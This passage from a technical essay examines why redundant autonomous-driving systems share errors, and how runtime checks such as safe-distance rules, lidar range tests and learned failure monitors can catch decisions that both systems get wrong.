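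Experience with conventional software suggests that such gaps are a major source of shared faults. Bishop reports that unclear or incomplete specifications were the main cause of faults shared by two or more programs in several early experiments. In one experiment with three versions of a reactor program, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Its share grew because the developers had already caught most of the coding mistakes.

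Separate teams sometimes misunderstand a specification in different ways. In the project with teams in three countries, every fault that testers found by comparing the final programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, not from coding. Five of these faults were in one program only, and two were shared by two programs. Comparing two programs can therefore detect many misreadings, but it will miss those that seem natural to both teams.

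This evidence appears to conflict with Knight and Leveson's experiment. They believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Ron and colleagues found one fault that came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and another, the mistake about circles, that did not. A clearer traffic rule would therefore remove some shared errors but leave others, such as a common misunderstanding of how far a lorry swings out when it turns.

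Keeping the teams apart may make misreadings more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately developed software versions for its 777 airliner. Separate development would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. If both driving teams instead ask the same legal expert what "divided" means, the answer can correct both systems, but they will share the error if the expert is wrong.

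### Decisions that hide errors until the same moment

The way a system combines its reasons to act can also make failures coincide. A car should brake if there is a red light, a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle. If both systems miss the stopped vehicle but brake for a red light, the decision is still right. Missing the vehicle changes the decision only when there is no other reason to brake, and that happens at the same time for both systems.

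Suppose each system independently misses the stopped vehicle in 1 scene out of 100, and a red light already requires braking in 90 of every 100 scenes. Each system then makes a wrong decision in 1 scene out of 1,000, and both are wrong in 1 out of 100,000. If their wrong decisions were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 scene out of a million. The actual rate is ten times higher because all of the wrong decisions fall in the 10% of scenes without a red light.

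Bishop calls this error masking and found it in the reactor programs, where it caused groups of coincident failures that researchers could not at first explain. The interceptor program also combines many conditions in this way, so he suggests that the Knight and Leveson experiment may be close to a worst case. In driving, masking can make the two systems' final decisions more correlated than the detectors behind them. Developing the systems separately has no effect on masking, because both must follow the rule that one good reason is enough to brake.

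### A shared base model

Developers often take a large network that someone else has trained on general images or text and train it further for their own task. Two driving companies may have separate engineers, cars and recordings but start from the same base model. If that model barely distinguishes a white trailer from a bright sky, both systems start with that weakness, and further training has to correct it. Unless the new recordings contain enough white trailers, both systems may miss one and fail to slow down. Separate development can reduce this shared cause of error but doesn't remove it.

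The available measurements come from models that write code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the benefit it would have had if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the wording of the request.

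However, using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In the repetition of the interceptor experiment, 21 programs failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs. Of the 52 pairs written with the same agent tool, 34 failed on exactly the same tests, as did 87 of the 158 pairs written with different tools. Companies may have trained the models on much of the same text, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the geometry.

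Better models may also be more alike in the errors they still make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this in 2025, even for language models from different companies. Whether it holds for driving systems is untested. The language models answered multiple-choice questions and had learned from overlapping collections of text, whereas driving companies collect many of their own recordings.

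Two systems that share no training should still show some of the same pattern. In the earlier example with 1% hard scenes, the secondary fails in about 42% of the scenes in which the primary fails. If both teams remove every error from the easy scenes, both systems become more accurate, but that share rises to 50% because the errors they made separately in easy scenes are gone and only those in hard scenes remain. A rising overlap between two improving systems would therefore not prove that they have a common base model. The check would miss a larger share of the primary's errors, but the primary would make fewer errors overall.

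### Two cars and one towed pickup

In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix struck the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. The company said the pickup was facing backwards at an angle across two lanes, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

The two cars ran the same software, so the collisions illustrate what happens when the primary and secondary are copies rather than different driving systems. If the first car had compared its decisions with those of a second copy, both would very probably have made the same prediction and the check would have raised no alarm. The same unusual scene led to the second collision, which shows that the first was not a momentary glitch.

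It is unknown whether another company's system would have avoided the pickup. Vehicles usually move in the direction they face, so any system that relies heavily on this could make the same mistake about a vehicle being towed backwards. A system that gave more weight to the pickup's measured motion might have predicted its path correctly, and comparing the two systems would then have raised an alarm.

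No public investigation from 2025 or 2026 appears to document two different driving systems making the same wrong decision for the same established cause. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because usually only one system is driving the car when it crashes. Investigators can identify a shared error only if the car also recorded what a second system would have done, or if someone later replays the sensor data through a second system.

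## Choosing a second system whose errors differ

Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes, so engineers have to compare candidates for the second system by the errors they make. They can run each candidate beside the primary system on labelled recordings, then count how often at least one of the two is right and how often both are.

### Coverage and certainty

Coverage is the share of cases that at least one system gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. In the ImageNet experiment, ResNet and VGG had a certainty of 66.0% and a coverage of 79.8%, so both were wrong on the other 20.2% of the images.

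The cases outside coverage are the joint failures. For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the difference between coverage and certainty is the share of cases in which the check raises an alarm. With more possible outputs, the check also raises an alarm for some joint failures.

Scoring each whole image as right or wrong works badly for object detection because one image can contain many objects. Suppose a photograph shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole image right, so coverage and certainty are both zero, even though the detectors differ on the bicycle.

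Nagao and Fumio Machida (October 2026) therefore count objects. An error is either a missed object or a false detection. For each image, they divide the number of errors that all detectors share by the total number of real objects and false detections. Coverage is one minus the average of this fraction over all images. Certainty uses the same formula, but counts errors that at least one detector makes. In the photograph, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

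These two numbers limit what any voting rule can achieve:

certainty ≤ reliability of the combined system ≤ coverage

The upper limit holds because voting can only select from the detectors' answers. If every detector misses the dog, no voting rule can recover it. The lower limit holds because a sensible rule keeps the answer whenever all the detectors are right. Engineers can calculate both limits before they choose a voting rule.

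### Seven detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida tested the measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the correct position of every object. They mounted five cameras at the front of a simulated car and recorded 2,000 images with each. They ran seven object detectors on the centre camera's images and calculated coverage and certainty for all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three.

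Two of the pairs show how much the choice of second system matters. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n belong to the same family of detectors. FCOS and SSD have different designs and use different image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which are the two from the ImageNet experiment. The first two rows of the table are published figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | YOLOv8n with YOLOv11n | FCOS with SSD |
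|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.855 | 0.929 |
| Certainty | 0.768 | 0.678 |
| Both wrong | 14.5% | 7.1% |
| Exactly one wrong | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| Average error rate of the two detectors | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Share of an average detector's errors that the other also makes | 77% | 36% |

The YOLO pair and the FCOS and SSD pair are almost equally accurate, but FCOS and SSD share only half as many errors. If each detector in a pair has the average error rate, a check that compares object lists would miss about 77% of the primary detector's errors with the YOLO pair and 36% with FCOS and SSD.

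Choosing detectors whose errors differ also increases disagreement. Exactly one detector is wrong on about 9% of objects for the YOLO pair and 25% for FCOS and SSD. When both detectors get the same object wrong, they don't disagree, but if those two errors fall on different objects, they cause two disagreements. At a fixed accuracy, removing one percentage point of joint failures therefore adds two points of disagreement.

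If the detectors in each pair err equally often, the primary is at fault in half of the disagreements whichever pair the engineers choose, so the extra alarms are as accurate as the others. FCOS and SSD produce about three times as many correct alarms and three times as many false ones. In a scene with ten objects, they would disagree on two or three on average, so a car could not brake for every disagreement. A check with such a pair would have to ignore objects that do not affect the car's path, or store the disagreements for later review.

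### What coverage can hide

Coverage can rise even when the detectors find no more real objects. Suppose an image contains ten real objects and two detectors both miss the same two, so coverage is 0.8. One detector then starts reporting ten ghosts. The total is now 20 objects, including the ghosts, and the other detector is right about all ten ghosts because it does not report them. Coverage rises to 0.9, although both detectors still miss the same two real objects.

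Certainty would reveal the problem in this example, because it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But it also falls when two good detectors make different mistakes, so the two measures cannot fully separate useful diversity from a large number of ghosts. The published totals combine missed objects and ghosts, so ghosts may account for some of the advantage of FCOS and SSD. An engineer worried about stopped vehicles should count the real objects that both detectors miss.

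Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures give higher coverage, and that pairs within the YOLO family share more errors. The results generally support this, but a different architecture does not guarantee higher coverage. SSD is in the pair with the highest coverage, but its pair with YOLOv5n has the lowest, at 0.842, slightly below all three pairs within the YOLO family. Engineers therefore still have to measure the pair they intend to use.

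Combining two systems may also fail to achieve the performance that their high coverage makes possible. Nagao and Machida combined detections by voting and scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. FCOS alone scored 0.570. Combined with SSD, it scored 0.551 when a detection from either was enough and 0.445 when both had to agree. By this measure, the pair with the highest coverage therefore did worse than FCOS alone. A disagreement check can still use such a pair, since it only has to detect that the answers differ.

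### More detectors or more cameras

Starting from YOLOv8n on the centre camera, Nagao and Machida built up one group by adding detectors and another by adding cameras.

| Number of versions | Different detectors, one camera: coverage | Different detectors: certainty | One detector, different cameras: coverage | Different cameras: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
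| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.886 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

Adding one different detector raised coverage as much as adding four cameras. The gains from adding detectors shrank quickly. The fifth detector added less than one percentage point of coverage but widened the gap between coverage and certainty by 4.5 points.

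The camera result is hard to interpret. The outermost cameras were only 0.6 metres to either side of the centre, so all five had nearly the same view. Nagao and Machida also scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, and the detector's score fell from 0.522 on the centre camera to 0.206 on one of the outermost. Part of this fall may come from the scoring. A detection counts as correct only if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, a sideways shift of 0.6 metres moves the box by a third of its width at any distance, which reduces the shared area to exactly half of the combined area. If they did not correct for the shift, they would have counted some good detections as errors.

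The experiment used only ordinary cameras, so it does not test different types of sensor. It also covers only one simulated town, and images from the same drive tend to resemble one another. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that their results may not hold for other data, and plan to repeat the work on real photographs. Their measures give every object in an image equal weight, so a missed parked car on a side street counts as much as a missed vehicle in the lane ahead.

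### What a third system adds

A third system can show which of two disagreeing systems is wrong, as long as only one of the three has failed. The table shows the result of comparing systems A, B and C in pairs.

| What has gone wrong | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Match | Match | Match |
| C alone is wrong | Match | Differ | Differ |
| A and B share an error | Match | Differ | Differ |
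| All three share an error | Match | Match | Match |

The comparisons identify C as the odd one out both when C alone is wrong and when A and B share an error. A majority vote therefore rejects C even when it is the only system that is right. The disagreement still raises an alarm, and the car might avoid a collision if it slows down in response, but if it follows the majority it will carry on with the wrong decision.

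Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give a general condition for identifying faulty parts from such comparisons. It extends earlier work on computers with many processors. Each comparison covers two possible failures. It always raises an alarm if one of them occurs, but may or may not do so if both occur, since two classifiers can give the same wrong label. Let *N* be the number of possible failures and κ the largest number that may occur together. The comparisons identify every failure correctly if three conditions hold:

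1. κ is at most (*N* − 1)/2.
2. Each possible failure is part of at least κ comparisons.
3. The comparisons connect the possible failures closely enough. Any group of *N* − 2κ + *q* of them must share comparisons with more than *q* failures outside the group, for every whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1.

If each system can fail in only one way and engineers compare every pair, the second and third conditions follow from the first. Two systems then cannot identify any failures, three can identify one, and five can identify two. With four systems, two that share an error tie with the two that are right.

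The condition limits how many systems can fail, whatever the cause. Comparing five systems can identify any two that fail, but if fog makes three of them miss the same stopped vehicle, the comparison will wrongly identify the two that detected it as faulty. Adding systems therefore helps only if a common cause is unlikely to affect a majority of them.

Antonante and colleagues applied their method in a simulator to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. They compared the obstacles reported by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the fusion step, two at a time. For each of the six pairs, they tested for missing or ghost obstacles, for wrong positions and for wrong classes, which made 18 tests. The fusion step takes its information from the three sensors, so if all three miss the stopped vehicle, the fused list will almost certainly omit it too, and its agreement with them is not further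 evidence that the lane is empty.

The test for missing obstacles compares only the number of obstacles on each list. If the camera misses a stopped vehicle and reports a nonexistent one elsewhere, the numbers can still match. The position test may catch this error, because it pairs up the obstacles and fails if the two in any pair are at least 2.5 metres apart. Running several tests on the same two lists can therefore find errors that one test would miss.

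### How often the majority is wrong

The CARLA results can be used to estimate how often two wrong detectors outvote a correct one. FCOS, SSD and RT-DETR had the highest coverage of any group of three, at 0.947, so all three were wrong on 5.3% of objects. The coverage of each pair within the group implies that exactly two were wrong on up to about 8%. A majority vote could therefore be wrong on up to about 14% of objects, compared with an average of about 20% for a single detector.

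Nagao and Machida recommend choosing as the third detector the one with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the existing two. When the existing two are FCOS and SSD, this rule correctly selects RT-DETR from the five remaining candidates, but it ranks the others poorly. YOLOv5n has the second-lowest average certainty but provides only the fourth-highest coverage. Low certainty can mean that a detector makes different errors or that it makes many. Engineers need labelled results to calculate certainty, so they can use the same results to calculate the coverage of each group of three directly.

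*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes giving each model's vote a different weight, which can settle a three-way split. When two of the three models agree, the result depends only on whether one model has more than half of the total weight. If one does, its answer always wins. Otherwise, the two models that agree outvote the third, even if they are both wrong.

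Gao and colleagues prefer to add up the probabilities that the models assign to each sign, giving more weight to models whose mistakes are less dangerous. A confident correct model can then outweigh two wrong models that are less confident. Suppose the sign shows a limit of 20 and the three models have equal weight. One gives 20 a probability of 0.9 and 70 a probability of 0.1, while each of the others gives 20 a probability of 0.4 and 70 a probability of 0.6. The totals are 1.7 for 20 and 1.3 for 70, so the car reads the sign correctly. If the two wrong models instead give 20 a probability of 0.1 and 70 a probability of 0.9, the totals are 1.1 for 20 and 1.9 for 70, and the car reads the sign as 70. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities may not reflect how likely the models are to be right.

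### Two blocked sensors on Flight 888T

Aircraft also rely on redundant sensors, and a 2008 accident shows how a single cause can affect two of them. On 27 November, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany as Flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before it was returned to its owner at the end of a lease. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published the official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010).

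The fault was in the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), a news article on the findings, explains that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and that water entered two of them and froze at altitude. According to Code7700, an aviation website that summarises the report, both stuck at almost identical positions.

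Two sensors stuck at the same angle keep agreeing however much the real angle changes. Their reading was probably also plausible, since it would have been roughly correct when they froze. In a majority vote among three sensors, the two stuck sensors would outvote a third that still worked.

At about 3,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident, states that the blocked sensors had disabled this protection. The crew did not know this and lost control. The shared sensor fault was only part of the cause. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators also cited the crew's lack of training for such flights, and AIN gives the pilots' improvised procedures as the main cause.

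The rinsing is more relevant to a driving system than the stall. Both sensors could have worked perfectly when they left the factory, and extensive testing of each would not have revealed that the same maintenance job could disable both. Two cameras behind the same windscreen are vulnerable to the same kind of failure. A secondary system that uses a different physical measurement avoids some of these shared causes.

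### Separate sensing channels

Most driving programs merge data from all their sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Weast objects that a system designed to rely on every sensor may not be able to drive safely if mud covers a camera or metal plates on the road cause radar errors. His two separate channels are meant to avoid this problem. They also give a disagreement check two pictures to compare, whereas merging the data early can remove the difference before any check can detect it.

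With only two channels, the car needs a rule for when they disagree, and that rule can protect against missed dangers or false alarms, but not both. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, it misses a danger only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report danger, it avoids most false alarms but misses every danger that either channel misses.

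How serious this is depends on the harm ghosts cause. Weast treats unnecessary braking as mainly a comfort problem, provided other drivers keep a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, 2017) treats ghosts as a safety problem because hard braking at high speed can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers do not always keep a safe distance, so the stricter view seems the better basis for design.

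The Mobileye paper therefore proposes at least three subsystems, each based on different technology, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Its sensing design combines cameras covering all directions, a detailed map, and a complementary system of radar and lidar. The map is not fully independent of the cameras, because cars with cameras collect its data, using software that recognises lane markings, kerbs and poles. If that software regularly misreads a certain kind of lane marking, the map may contain the same mistake as the live camera system.

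### Approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that the subsystems fail with complete independence. They define two failures as "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If *c* is 1, the two systems fail together no more often than independent systems would, and if *c* is 10, they may fail together up to ten times as often. The definition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often than chance is desirable.

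Suppose each of three subsystems misses a danger with probability at most *p*. A majority vote misses the danger only if at least two subsystems do. For each of the three pairs, the probability that both subsystems miss it is at most *cp*², so the vote misses it with probability at most 3*cp*². The same reasoning applies to ghosts, so the probability that the vote makes either kind of mistake is at most 6*cp*².

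The target is one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to show directly. Under the formula with *c* = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore say that roughly 100,000 examples are enough to test each subsystem.

The formula treats *c* as a fixed number that stays the same as the subsystems improve. Under that assumption, even a *c* of 100 would raise the requirement only tenfold, to one mistake of each kind per subsystem in about 775,000 hours. Suppose instead that whenever one subsystem makes a mistake, each of the others has a 1% chance of making it too, because some scenes are hard for all of them. The probability that a pair fails together is then 0.01*p* instead of *cp*². To meet the target, each subsystem could make each kind of mistake only once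 in 60 million hours, and *c* would be about 600,000. The proposed test would be far too short to verify that rate.

### Whether different sensors justify the assumption

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting a small *c*. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report a ghost because the fog reflects its light. The analysis counts misses and ghosts separately, so a camera miss and a lidar ghost do not count as a joint failure.

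These are good reasons to prefer different sensors to a second camera, but they do not establish a value of *c*. Fog can still hide the same vehicle from both a camera and a lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that in fog a lidar's false warnings would make the car drive slowly, so unnecessary braking would do little harm. That answers the concern about ghosts, but it does not help when neither sensor detects a stopped vehicle.

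Measurements of frequent errors can also make *c* look reassuringly small. On the nuScenes recordings, the camera and lidar detectors both missed 31.2% of objects, compared with the 21.3% expected if their misses were independent, so *c* was about 1.5. But with error rates this high, *c* could not have exceeded 1.9 even if the camera had missed every object that the lidar missed. When failures are rare, *c* can be much larger, up to 10,000 for two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

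A safety case that relies on a small *c* therefore needs evidence about failures as rare as the ones it is meant to rule out. The developer must provide that evidence, because using a different sensor makes some shared causes of failure less likely but does not show how many remain. Measuring *c* directly, like measuring ρ, would take about as much driving as testing the whole system.

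## Checks on the road that do not rely on the second system's opinion

A disagreement check misses shared errors because it only compares the two systems' decisions with each other. A car can also check a decision using a rule of physics, measured distances, how unusual the scene looks, or what a driver sees. A fully independent check would use one of these standards and would not fail for the same reasons as the two systems. Most available checks meet only the first condition, because they share a sensor, a set of training images or a view of the road with the two systems.

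### The safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that turns the legal duty to drive with reasonable care into formulas. It comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One formula gives the smallest safe gap to a car ahead that is moving in the same direction. It assumes a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately:

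*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *at*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *t* is the rear car's response time. (The original symbol is ρ, which here stands for error correlation.)
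- *a* is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- *b*<sub>min</sub> is the weakest braking the rear car may use after that.
- *b*<sub>max</sub> is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> is 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the car ahead is standing still, the last term is zero and the safe gap is about 68 metres.

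If both systems decide to hold speed 40 metres behind the moving car, the disagreement check raises no alarm, but the safe-distance rule flags the decision because the gap is about 3 metres too small. Under the rule, the automated car has its half-second response time and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. In the stopped-vehicle scene, the gap becomes unsafe at 68 metres, 0.9 seconds before the automated car reaches the 50-metre point, where it can stop only by braking at 4 m/s² without delay.

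This rule can raise an alarm when no crash is coming. With a gap of 40 metres, the worst case ends in a collision at about 18 km/h, but if the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops with 5 metres to spare. At 20 m/s, 40 metres is also a two-second gap, which many drivers learn as a safe following distance. How often the rule raises an alarm depends heavily on the assumed values.

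| Change to the example with both cars at 20 m/s | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², for instance on a wet road | 62 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 63 m |

If engineers assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, the rule treats every car ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally then, and they want regulators to choose the values. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, *b*<sub>max</sub>, the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

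Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, under the rule's assumptions, a car that always responds as the rule requires will never hit the car ahead from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof for motion along the lane and a way to translate the model into Python code so that the proof still holds. The code includes monitors that measure whether simulated cars move as the model assumes. The rule sets a limit for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one, so a small program can run it without either driving system's planner.

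### When the rule has no car to apply to

The proof covers the rule's logic but not the measurements the rule uses. In the earlier example of a camera tilted by half a degree, both systems estimated that a vehicle was 70 metres away when it was actually 50. A safe-distance check that used the same estimate would compare 70 metres with the required 68 and raise no alarm.

If neither system has perceived the vehicle, the gap to it cannot be calculated unless separate sensing detects it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the rules as a matter of "nominal safety", which concerns whether a car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. The safe-distance rule can therefore catch a shared planning error, such as following too closely, but not a shared perception error if it relies on the same perception.

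*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this limit. Reactive safety methods respond to a hazard only after the car has observed or reliably inferred it. Proactive methods prepare for several possibilities before it is clear which one is real, much as a driver gets ready to brake at a crossing hidden from view.

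A simple check could compare the car's speed with the length of road it can see. If a bend hides everything beyond 30 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 49 km/h or less. If both systems plan to take the bend at 72 km/h, the check flags both plans without needing to detect a vehicle. It doesn't help when the road is in plain view and both systems overlook a vehicle standing on it.

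A rule also catches only the type of mistake it describes. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe at each moment but wrong for the trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Three monitors that looked only for local dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that also predicted the rest of the trip had a detection rate of 59% and raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%. The researchers designed both the faults and the monitor, so these percentages are weak evidence about real roads. But local monitors would be expected to miss such faults. For example, if an outdated map leads both systems into a closed but empty lane, a rule about following distance would not detect the error because there is no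 car ahead.

### Range measurements in the planned path

A more direct test does not require recognizing objects. A program can take a lidar's raw distance measurements, discard those from the road surface, and raise an alarm if more than a few of the rest lie in the car's planned path and within its stopping distance.

This test compares the decision with measured distances, so it can catch recognition errors that both systems share. Two networks that learned to ignore overturned lorries may both miss one, but the lorry still reflects laser light, and the test works without identifying it.

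Whether such a check works depends partly on how many lidar measurements an object produces. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams at 50 metres are about 17 centimetres apart sideways and 35 centimetres apart in height. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high then produces about 40 measurements, which is hard to miss. A tyre lying flat, 60 centimetres wide and 20 high, produces three or four at most, and none if it lies between two rows of beams. If as few as three measurements triggered an alarm, spray and drifting leaves would also set it off.

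The program also has to locate the road surface. If the stored angle of the lidar is wrong by half a degree, the road 50 metres ahead appears about 44 centimetres too high or too low. The program classifies the road as an obstacle if it appears too high, and can discard a low obstacle as road if it appears too low.

The test shares other failures with the two driving systems. Dense fog or dirt on the lidar can remove the measurements that all three depend on. If both systems fail to predict that a pedestrian will step into the road, the test misses the error too, because the pedestrian is not yet in the planned path. The test also does not check for red lights. It is most useful when both driving systems rely mainly on cameras, because it then adds a sensor as well as a different method.

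*Drive the Thoughts*, by Yu, Feng and Elbaum, compares several monitors for one driving model, including a related test called "Time Headway". This monitor draws a region in front of the car that is as long as the distance the car covers in two seconds and widens by up to 6 metres on each side. It raises an alarm if the box around any other road user overlaps the region. Unlike a range test, it works with boxes around road users, so it cannot react to a kerb or a fallen tree. Another difference is that the region depends on the car's speed, not its planned path, so it can cover neighbouring lanes that the car does not plan to enter. In the stopped-vehicle scene, the region is 40 metres long, so the alarm comes when the car already needs to brake at 5 m/s².

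### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input, such as the Anomaly Monitor in the Connected Dependability Cage, compares the current scene with the training data without evaluating the driving decision.

One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild ordinary road images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual. Yu and colleagues adapted a detector of this type, called SelfOracle, and trained it on about 126,000 simulated camera images from 630 scenes. They set the threshold for reconstruction error so that the detector should flag about 5% of ordinary input.

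Such a detector works best on shared errors that come from gaps in the training data, such as a vehicle that neither system has seen before. It works poorly on errors that come from labels, because an overturned lorry looks familiar to the detector if the training images contain many that labellers ignored. Most of the hard scenes in Eckhardt and Lee's model need not look unusual either. A stopped vehicle in an ordinary lane is dangerous because of where it is, but the image as a whole may closely resemble thousands of others.

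The measurements so far are mixed. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether novelty predicts errors in two driving networks. They measured novelty by how unusual each network's internal representation of a scene was compared with the training data. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

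Novelty scored between 0.64 and 0.73 for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around the car. For VAD, a network that plans the car's path, it scored 0.50 and 0.53, which is close to useless. Novelty may therefore help predict when a network will draw a lane badly, but these results don't support using it to warn of bad plans. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, while those for unfamiliar input rely heavily on tests. A designer cannot calculate in advance which unfamiliar scenes such a detector will catch.

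### Monitors that read a model's internal signals

Engineers can also train a monitor to recognise failures directly. They run the driving network on labelled recordings, note where it fails, and train a much smaller network to predict those failures from the driving network's internal signals. This monitor can flag a decision even when the second system agrees with it, provided the recordings contained similar failures.

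This approach seems promising because a network's internal signals may show that a scene is difficult even when its final output does not. Advani and colleagues tested this on VAD by comparing three monitors. One used 512 internal values, another used only 24 ordinary values (the car's motion, the navigation command, such as "turn left", and the path VAD had planned), and the third used both.

| Failure to predict | Internal signals | Ordinary observations | Both |
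|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path is on average more than 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path is more than 1 m to one side of the human driver's after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Planned path touches the edge of the road, and the human driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |

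The internal signals predict failures, but ordinary observations predict them at least as well, and combining the two brought no statistically clear improvement over ordinary observations alone. The same was true of LaneSegNet, where the internal signals scored 0.780 and the network's own output scored 0.825.

The comparison in the first two rows may favor the ordinary monitor, because the failure there is a difference between the planned path and the human driver's, and the monitor receives the planned path as an input. Advani and colleagues therefore included the last two rows, where failures depend on the road edge and on other road users, neither of which the ordinary monitor receives. The internal signals still gave no clear advantage.

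The scores may also overstate how well these monitors detect wrong decisions. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a final heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's, the navigation command alone scored 0.795. Such failures are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. Within sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance.

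The researchers also set aside the fifth of the scenes that each monitor rated riskiest. They counted a plan as a failure if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human driver's path avoided. Failures made up 31.4% of all scenes. Among the remaining scenes, the rate fell to 20.0% with the monitor that used internal signals and 17.1% with the one that used ordinary observations. The internal monitor removed about 49% of the failures and the ordinary one about 57%. That is useful, but the human driver's path is only one acceptable path, so a plan that merely brakes a little earlier can count as a failure.

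These monitors share the driving system's inputs. If a blocked camera leaves no trace of a stopped vehicle, neither the internal signals nor the planned path can reveal the vehicle. The monitors also learn from labelled failures, so their training omits any failure that the labels miss. Advani and colleagues tested only two networks and deliberately simple monitors, so a more elaborate monitor might still find something useful in the internal signals. For now, their result is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a system whose inner workings are secret, because a monitor that uses only the car's motion, its command and its planned path may work just as well as one that uses the internal signals.

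### Comparing a model's reasoning with its path

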